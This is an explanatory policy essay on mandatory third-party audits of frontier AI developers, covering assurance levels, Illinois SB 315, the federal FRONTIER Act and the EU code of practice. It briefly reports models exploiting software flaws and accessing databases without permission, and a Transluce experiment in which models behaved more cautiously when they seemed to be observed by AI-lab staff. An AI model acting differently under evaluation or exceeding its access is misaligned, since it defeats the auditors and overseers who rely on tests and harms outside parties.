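# Should governments require audits of frontier AI developers? Unpriced harms and the burden on innovators

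## What a frontier AI audit is and what it means to require one

A frontier AI audit is an independent, evidence-based check on whether a company that builds the most capable AI systems is as safe and secure as it claims to be. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still mostly assess themselves. A developer tests its new model, writes up the results and tells the public that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the developer is wrong, other people bear part of the harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained access to outside databases without permission. The owner of such a database may not be a customer of the developer.

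Outsiders also have few ways to check the developer's account. Much of the evidence is confidential, some of it for good reason, since a full description of a safeguard helps people defeat it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The few with more access worked under private contracts that left the developer much influence over timing, scope and publication. Miles Brundage, the lead author, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for audits. He complains that AI companies assess their own work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

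Governments are now deciding whether to make outside checks compulsory. An audit mandate is a law that requires certain developers to undergo an audit. What it achieves depends a good deal on which developers it covers and what kind of audit it requires.

### Which systems count as frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are at most a year behind the best available, judged on a wide range of tests of general capability. A system therefore stops qualifying once it falls more than a year behind. They chose capability as the criterion because it is more directly related to risk than money or computing power is.

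Legislators have mostly identified frontier models by computing power instead. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The act places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

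A compute threshold lets a company work out in advance whether the law applies to it, but the threshold can fail to track what a model can do. Developers now get a growing share of their systems' ability from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. New York's count includes reinforcement learning but appears to leave out the computation a model uses in answering, so two models with the same legal status could differ a lot in ability. The capability definition could exclude a system trained on a narrow and dangerous body of data, because such a system may score poorly on general benchmarks.

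### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, verification and assessment, terms that people confuse in debate. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. Giving a model two hundred hacking tasks and counting its successes is an evaluation. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as that a training run used as much computation as the developer reported. Assessment is the general word for either or both.

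An audit is a rigorous assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, so that others can rely on its finding that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In a frontier AI audit, a third party does both evaluation and verification, with deep and secure access to non-public information. By this definition, a university group that tests a chatbot through its public interface is not auditing it, though the group may learn something valuable.

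The auditor also examines the company as well as the individual model. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the reasons for this. A company may control its flagship product well while its own staff use a riskier version with wider permissions. It may also guard the public product carefully but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on poorly protected machines. A thief who copies the weights can then run the model without any of the safeguards. An audit of the product alone could therefore be accurate and still mislead outsiders about the danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and they want auditors to examine computing hardware and release decisions as well as models. The risks to be assessed are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and harms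 that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

### How much confidence an audit justifies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by what the auditor gets to see and what the auditor has to accept without checking. They propose these levels because audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. For example, an auditor who spent three weeks with a company and one who spent three years could both report that they found no serious problem.

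| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system over a few weeks or months, through its programming interface, with safety filters on and off; a small set of internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Feasible; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Key systems over several months, with a partial view of their internals; samples of logs, records of computing use and of decisions; staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
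| AAL-3, high | All models in full over several years, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything at AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Very little: that nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers, and that well-studied cryptography holds | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

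A typical AAL-1 finding would be that, within three weeks of testing, the auditor saw no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps in the paperwork, but it cannot show whether staff follow that paperwork. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call it an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks whether its release decisions followed its release rules. This exposes negligence and selective reporting, but would probably miss a hidden training run or a long effort at concealment.

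Only the two upper levels deal with deliberate deception. AAL-4 borrows its standard of proof from arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. The table's dates for these levels were guesses that assumed heavy investment would start soon. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A legislature that took their advice today would get audits that catch carelessness, but it should not expect them to catch a developer determined to lie.

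Auditors at every level rely to some extent on tests, but they learn little from a test if the model acts differently when it detects a tester. Krywko's September 2026 Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied the user's apparent identity. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the model's answers tended to be more cautious and its reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, and we can only guess whether a model would respond to an outside auditor in the same way. But the behaviour has become harder to spot, because older models sometimes revealed it in their written reasoning and newer ones no longer do.

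### What the auditor measures against

An auditor also needs a standard to judge the developer against. One candidate is the developer's own safety framework, the published document that explains how the company identifies and manages severe risks. The framework already exists and fits the company, but the company wrote it, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. Brundage and colleagues observe that such frameworks often treat a risk as unacceptable only if it is very high, and that claims about how well safeguards work are often vague.

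An audit can instead check a developer against a statute. Illinois has enacted the first American state law to require such an audit. From 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls. This is partly firmer than a check against the company's own promises. But existing statutes mostly require a developer to have a safety policy and set few requirements for what the policy must achieve, so an auditor will spend much of the time checking whether the company follows rules it wrote itself. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* welcomes the Illinois law as modest progress and urges other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework.

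That leaves an outside standard, which a profession, a standards body or a regulator might write. There is not yet agreement on how to conduct an audit or on how safe a developer has to be. Krywko found that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves, although evaluators have begun to agree on rules about their own independence and access. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected to a bill because it would have required compliance with audits that have no defined method. Agreement on how safe a developer has to be is difficult partly for scientific reasons. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to measure, and that experts agree little about which risks are important. Agreement on audit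 methods looks easier to reach, since financial auditors have shown that a profession can settle its methods, while nobody has yet settled how much risk from an AI system is too much.

### What a government can do about audits

A government can let companies decide whether to be audited, as the United States has largely done at the federal level. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a federal preference for voluntary safeguards, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business customers and insurers could still push developers towards audits by asking for one before they buy or insure, The Decoder reported. Developers may also volunteer for audits, in which case they set the terms themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk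 teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law whom Krywko interviewed, expects redaction to become a commercial and political question.

A government can also choose to buy AI services only from developers that have passed an audit. Or it can reward audits in law, and the European Union does something close to this with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that signs the code accepts independent external evaluation, at least where it can find qualified assessors, and in return the authorities presume that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Some have proposed protection from lawsuits as a larger reward. Brundage and colleagues are wary of this because giving broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave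 almost everyone worse off.

The strictest option is a legal mandate. Illinois has one, and several bills in Congress would create one nationally, though none has become law. Even a mandate leaves many questions open, including who does the auditing. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing, because most governments struggle to hire enough experts and they would rather not concentrate oversight in a single institution. The government would set rules on auditors' independence and competence and punish negligent auditors.

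Documenting a problem changes nothing if the developer may ignore the finding. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, arguing that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools. A legislature might add a release hold, which keeps a model off the market until a review is finished, but an audit mandate does not automatically include one. Under the draft federal bill that Anthropic has circulated, registered evaluators would report imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Only a federal judge could then halt the model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

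### The mandate as a hedge

The usual argument for requiring audits, rather than leaving them voluntary, begins with negative externalities, which are harms that fall on someone other than the person who causes them. A driver who puts off repairing worn brakes, for example, saves the whole repair bill, while pedestrians bear part of the danger. If the driver expects to pay in full for any injury, through damages or a higher insurance premium, the externality is priced and the repair seems worth the money. Otherwise the externality is unpriced, and the driver will tend to repair the brakes too late. Many countries respond by requiring regular vehicle inspections. An audit mandate applies the same reasoning to AI developers, on the assumption that they too don't pay for all the harm they might cause.

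Brundage and colleagues accept that customers and insurers might put enough pressure on developers by themselves. They also accept that this pressure might fall short, because some developers sell little to businesses, some see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, and profits in a young industry may be years away. They write that direct mandates "hedge against a scenario" in which market forces are too weak to secure safety, for example because of unpriced externalities. But they also warn that mandates could overstep and "burden innovators without a commensurate safety and security benefit".

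A hedge is a known cost that someone accepts to limit a possible loss. Homeowners pay for fire insurance every year, and buying it is not a mistake just because most houses never burn. Similarly, the fact that developers might have behaved well without an audit mandate is not a decisive objection to one. But a mandate is a less certain hedge than insurance. An insurer owes a fixed sum after a fire, whereas an audit helps only if it leads somebody to prevent a harm that would otherwise have occurred. The burden of a mandate is also uncertain, since it includes the loss of products that a small company might decide not to launch. A mandate could therefore fail as a hedge even if markets fail badly.

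Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, says that his institute wants auditing to become "effective and universal", and the paper's many co-authors include people who work for organisations that assess AI systems. They have good reason to favour mandates, but they don't ask for a particular one. Their formal recommendation is that governments write audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest terms for fields such as health and defence. They describe this as a middle course between inaction and an industry-wide mandate, and as a starting point that could inform later steps. They also discuss a legal requirement for developers above some threshold, perhaps with higher assurance levels at higher thresholds, but they recommend no specific path, largely because the standards auditors would apply are still unsettled. They acknowledge that procurement rules do not reach a developer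 that sells nothing to the government.

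## Audit requirements enacted and proposed

Lawmakers have mostly not tried starting with procurement. The main American proposals would require every developer above a certain size to hire an outside auditor, whoever its customers are. They differ most on what the auditor must judge. Some would have the auditor check whether the company followed its own safety rules, while the most ambitious would also have the auditor judge whether those rules are good enough. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern the auditors themselves, and other bills would have government do the testing. None of these bills would require a developer to hire an auditor.

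### The clauses that failed

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Starting in 2026, developers of these models would have had to hire a third-party auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill's safety duties, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September but did not single out the audit clause. He objected to the bill's scope, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous in sensitive settings.

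Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. One version delayed annual audits until 2030, and legislators then removed the requirement before passing the bill. Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual audit, but legislators dropped it before passing the bill in June 2025. The cuts may have been concessions to technology companies, which lobbied against both bills, but worries about cost or a shortage of qualified auditors could also explain them. Neither law as enacted requires an annual audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out.

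### Illinois

Illinois then required audits of large frontier developers, which California and New York had declined to do. The state senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite what Mondaq describes as strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state law that regulates AI developers. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The thresholds match California's, at more than 10^26 training operations and more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

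The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, to publish a report with each new frontier model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections. The Skadden alert on Mondaq describes the audit more broadly, as covering the act's obligations in general.

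The audit goes beyond compliance with the act and the developer's own framework in only one respect. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior staff to carry out these duties and given them real power, which calls for some judgment of quality. Section 10 does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework's risk thresholds are strict enough or whether the safeguards work.

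Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will spend two weeks trying to break a model's safeguards before release. The auditor would check whether they did, and perhaps whether anyone had the authority to delay the release if they broke the safeguards. The audit would not cover whether two weeks is long enough, and the auditor would not have to test the model.

The ban on false statements might widen this a little. If a developer publicly claims that its safeguards reliably block help with biological weapons when its own test results show the opposite, it may be in breach of Section 10, and the auditor would have to report a material deviation. But the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it's hard to know how far an auditor would pursue the point.

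The act also requires the framework to address only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A break-in that costs an outside company $50 million would be an unpriced harm if the developer never paid for it, but the framework need not address risks of that size.

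#### What Illinois demands of auditors

An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although nobody has settled what those are for frontier AI. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Illinois does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice, so an accounting firm that brings in a few safety researchers as contractors could probably qualify.

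Illinois legislators used late amendments to clarify auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. According to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, a group called Secure AI, and Anthropic. Anthropic, one of the companies to be audited, therefore had some influence on the terms.

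The developer must give the auditor all unredacted materials reasonably necessary for the audit. It may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor's report must describe the method, the information reviewed, any material deviations and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed.

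State officials seem to see little more of the report than the public does. The act entitles the attorney general and the emergency management agency to see it "with redactions". Its public-records exemptions account for the possibility that they will receive unredacted copies, but Section 10 gives them no clear right to demand one.

A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The same penalties apply to a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so an audit report that lists serious deviations could give the attorney general most of the evidence needed for a case. Only the attorney general, not private citizens, can sue under the act.

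### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

A month before Pritzker signed, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months to check compliance with their safety plans. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the auditors would have had full access to records, personnel and systems, and that each violation could have cost the violator up to $1 million per day. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have certified the auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to Tech Times' *Federal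 AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The audit duty would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, a short time for an auditing profession that barely exists. The public argument was mostly about another provision of the draft, which would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO among the groups that scrutinised this preemption, and two software and technology trade associations among the draft's supporters. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft even as a basis for talks.

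Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills so that fewer committees would have to handle each part, as Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They introduced the frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

#### Two tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but changes the size test. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. These figures include affiliates.

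The federal bill would cover some companies that the Illinois act misses. A laboratory that has spent $2 billion and earned $60 million over three years is large under the federal bill but falls below the Illinois revenue threshold. Conversely, a company that earns $600 million a year and has spent only $800 million on AI in three years comes under the Illinois act but would escape the federal audit. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, co-sponsor Scott Franklin defended the spending test, saying it spares smaller innovators. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if training becomes much cheaper, a developer could build something dangerous while spending too little to be audited.

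Every large developer would need a yearly compliance audit, starting a year after enactment. Much of the wording matches the Illinois act, including the rules on competence, financial ties and payment. The auditor would check compliance with the developer's framework and assess its internal controls. The main improvement is a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer pass easily by promising very little. The auditor would also have a right to timely access to staff and systems as well as documents.

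#### A judgment on whether safeguards are adequate

Besides undergoing the compliance audit, each very large developer would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess, on a continuing basis, whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. This assessment would cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as the products it releases. Neither the Illinois act nor the June draft, as Broadband Breakfast described it, requires such an assessment.

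The IVO would measure adequacy against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer reaches that level if its safeguards are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. This cost-benefit test could be quite permissive. For example, a model might have a one in a thousand chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, an expected loss of ten lives. If the IVO expected the model to save a hundred lives through medical research, the model would pass on a literal reading. The bill does not specify how to value benefits, or whether the developer's profits count alongside benefits to the public.

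Much therefore depends on licensing. An organisation that wants to become an IVO must propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate before granting a licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because a licensed IVO would be immune from suits over a catastrophe unless victims could prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

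The IVO would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. The developer would post a redacted version on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. If the IVO learned that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have to file a supplementary report within seven days. Federal officials could see the unredacted report on request, and state attorneys general who opted in could challenge redactions that seemed too broad.

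A developer might refuse to fix a problem the IVO finds. If the IVO decided the danger was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding, and that violations could cost $10 million per day.

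The bill would impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day on a very large developer that fails to hire an IVO, refuses access or withholds a required report. Short of imminent danger, however, it does not clearly punish one that replies to the recommendations on time but does not act on them. The Under Secretary's rules might close this gap, because the bill calls for provisions on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such provisions, a developer could publish an adverse assessment and carry on, subject only to the reactions of customers, investors and prosecutors.

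#### State law and Trahan's revision

The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on third-party auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. If Congress passed the bill in that form before 2028, developers might never undergo an audit under the Illinois law. Illinois has partly prepared for this. Its act lets the state accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law requires substantially equivalent or stricter audits and other conditions are met.

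In November 2026 Trahan was reworking the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one (floor preemption). It would also expand incident reporting and add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

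### Anthropic's draft and the developers' support for mandates

Anthropic's own draft bill would also require outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, to review each covered developer and its models regularly. The company has shared the draft only privately, so the penalties and the interval between reviews are not public. In a June framework, Anthropic proposed covering only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Baker Botts notes that the draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation and bar every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model.

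CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it has backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could support the IVO requirement, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), which relies on Politico. OpenAI has not endorsed the bill as a whole. The week before, it had also backed a California bill to accredit independent assessors.

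This support weakens the claim that leading developers could not tolerate a mandate, but it is weaker evidence that the mandates they favour would do much good. Both the FRONTIER Act as introduced and Anthropic's draft would replace at least some state requirements with a single federal one, which a company might want even if it expected no safety benefit from audits. Whether OpenAI supports the IVO requirement in Trahan's version, which would leave stricter state laws in place, will be more telling.

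### The European code of practice

The European Union provides for outside evaluation less directly. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. But it lets providers do the evaluations themselves.

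Signatories to the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators take part in assessing their models. A signatory may do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. After release, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to the model. They report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where these would help to assess or reduce the risks.

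Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't prove it conclusively. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the act but not of the code as such. The external evaluators mainly test models and have no general task of verifying what a company claims about its own conduct, so the arrangement is narrower than a frontier AI audit.

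### The measures compared

| Measure | Developers covered | What the outsider judges | How often | Who may do it | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Model above 10^26 operations; revenue over $500 million a year | Compliance with Section 10, including the developer's own framework; internal controls | Yearly | Any competent third party without financial ties | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 2028 |
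| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier model; revenue over $500 million a year | Compliance with the developer's safety plan | Every six months | Licensed IVO | $1 million per violation per day | None; the FRONTIER Act took its place |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Model above 10^26 operations; over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Compliance with the developer's framework; internal controls | Yearly | Any competent third party without financial ties | $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
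| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | As above, but revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | In addition, whether safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | Licensed IVO | $1 million per violation per day | One year after an IVO is licensed and available |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models; over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research (June framework) | The developer and its models | Regularly | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Not public | Not public |
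| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Risks of the model | For new models, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### Prospects in the new Congress

According to Saxena, Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December on a bill combining it with the rest of the package. If Congress does not pass the act before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

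They would do so in a different Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they are four votes short of the 60 normally needed to overcome a filibuster, and they are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. An audit mandate will still need Republican support, which makes Obernolte's reluctance over the revision important. Preemption is probably a large part of a mandate's appeal to Republicans and industry, and floor preemption removes much of that appeal.

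The audit requirement itself has support from several sides. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena's outlet that third-party auditing already appeals to both large developers and safety advocates. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists 11 bipartisan co-sponsors for the FRONTIER Act but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. The bill will also compete with more drastic bills, such as Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Wiener, whose audit clauses failed twice in California, has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

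If Congress does not act, Illinois will hold the first required audits in 2028, and other states may adopt similar requirements. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

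## The case for a mandate: harms that developers do not pay for

Whether other legislatures should copy Illinois depends first on whether developers would take enough care without a law. Economists have an old argument that they would not, which Arthur Pigou set out in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was industrial smoke, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. A factory owner pays for coal and labour but not for the soot on the neighbours' washing, and so burns too much coal, even without malice or ignorance. Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the damage, so that the owner has to take the damage into account.

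Stein, Gandhi and colleagues apply the argument to AI in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024). They write that developers of advanced AI may impose severe costs on "unconsenting third parties", that such externalities require government intervention, and that auditing is an important way to intervene. "Require" is too strong, because an intervention can cost more than the harm it prevents, but a government does have something to gain by acting on an unpriced harm.

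The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, which the cost of developing the product does not include. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. AI can easily cause such harm. If a criminal uses a model to write software that steals a million people's records, each victim may lose only a little, some of the fraud may come years later, and investigators may never learn which model helped.

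### How much care a developer would buy

A small model shows how large the shortfall could be. Suppose a developer can spend money on care, meaning anything that makes a disaster less likely, such as testing, safeguards or better security. Let x be its spending in a year, in millions of dollars. With no care at all, the chance of a disaster that year is p0. Each extra million removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains, so the risk after spending x is

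p(x) = p0·e^(−kx)

where k measures how well care works. A disaster costs society L, but the developer expects to pay only a share s of that, through damages, insurance premiums and lost business. If it looks only at its own costs, it will choose x to minimise

x + s·p(x)·L

It keeps spending until another dollar of care saves it exactly one dollar in expected payments, which happens when s·k·p(x)·L = 1. Solving for x gives

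x = ln(s·k·p0·L) / k

Society bears the whole loss, so the best level of spending for society comes from the same formula with s = 1. Subtracting one from the other gives

shortfall = ln(1/s) / k

These formulas apply when s·k·p0·L is at least 1. Below that, the first dollar spent on care saves the developer less than a dollar, so the developer spends nothing on care.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let p0 be 1 percent a year, L $100 billion, k 0.02 per $1 million and s 10 percent. The developer spends about $35 million a year, which leaves a yearly risk of 0.5 percent. Spending about $150 million would be best for society and would leave a risk of 0.05 percent. The total cost to society, counting both the spending and the expected loss, would then fall from about $535 million a year to about $200 million, a net saving of about $335 million a year.

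The developer has no financial reason to move to the better level of care on its own. Doing so would cost it another $115 million and save it only $45 million in expected payments, leaving it about $70 million worse off, even though outsiders would gain about $405 million.

The result is very sensitive to s, as the table shows with the other numbers unchanged.

| Share of the loss the developer pays | Spending on care | Yearly risk left | Total yearly cost | Excess over the best level |
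|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $150 million | 0.05% | $200 million | None |
| 50% | $115 million | 0.1% | $215 million | $15 million |
| 25% | $80 million | 0.2% | $280 million | $81 million |
| 10% | $35 million | 0.5% | $535 million | $335 million |
| 5% or less | Nothing | 1% | $1 billion | $800 million |

A developer that pays for half the harm it causes behaves almost as well as one that pays for all of it. Advocates of a mandate therefore have to show that the unpaid share is large. Showing that some harm goes unpaid is not enough, because that is true of nearly every industry.

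They also can't rely on the size of a possible catastrophe alone. As long as the developer buys some care, the excess cost in this model depends only on s and k. If L were ten times larger and s stayed at 10 percent, the developer would buy enough extra care to return its expected payments to their previous level, and the excess would still be $335 million. A larger disaster strengthens the argument mainly by lowering s, because no company can pay out more than it owns. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers have reached this limit.

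The model assumes that p0, k and L are known, but nobody knows them for AI. Stein and colleagues concede that the externalities are difficult to estimate reliably. The model also leaves out conscience, and managers who care about strangers will act as if s were higher than it is. There is also little direct evidence on what developers do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of Bengio's review, compared AI harms to pollution and tobacco but noted that studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Its concern was based on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

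A related problem is that safety research is expensive at the start and much of its benefit goes to others, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out. A developer that discovers a better way to detect dangerous requests pays the full cost of the research, while its rivals can copy the method once they learn of it. So each developer has some reason to wait for another to do the work.

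### Customers who cannot see what they are buying

Customers, unlike the outsiders Pigou described, can choose to pay more for a product that is less likely to leak their data or delete their files. But they may not do so if they cannot tell which product is safer. George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* explains why, using the example of used cars. Sellers know whether a car is good and buyers do not, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less, and in the extreme case only bad cars remain.

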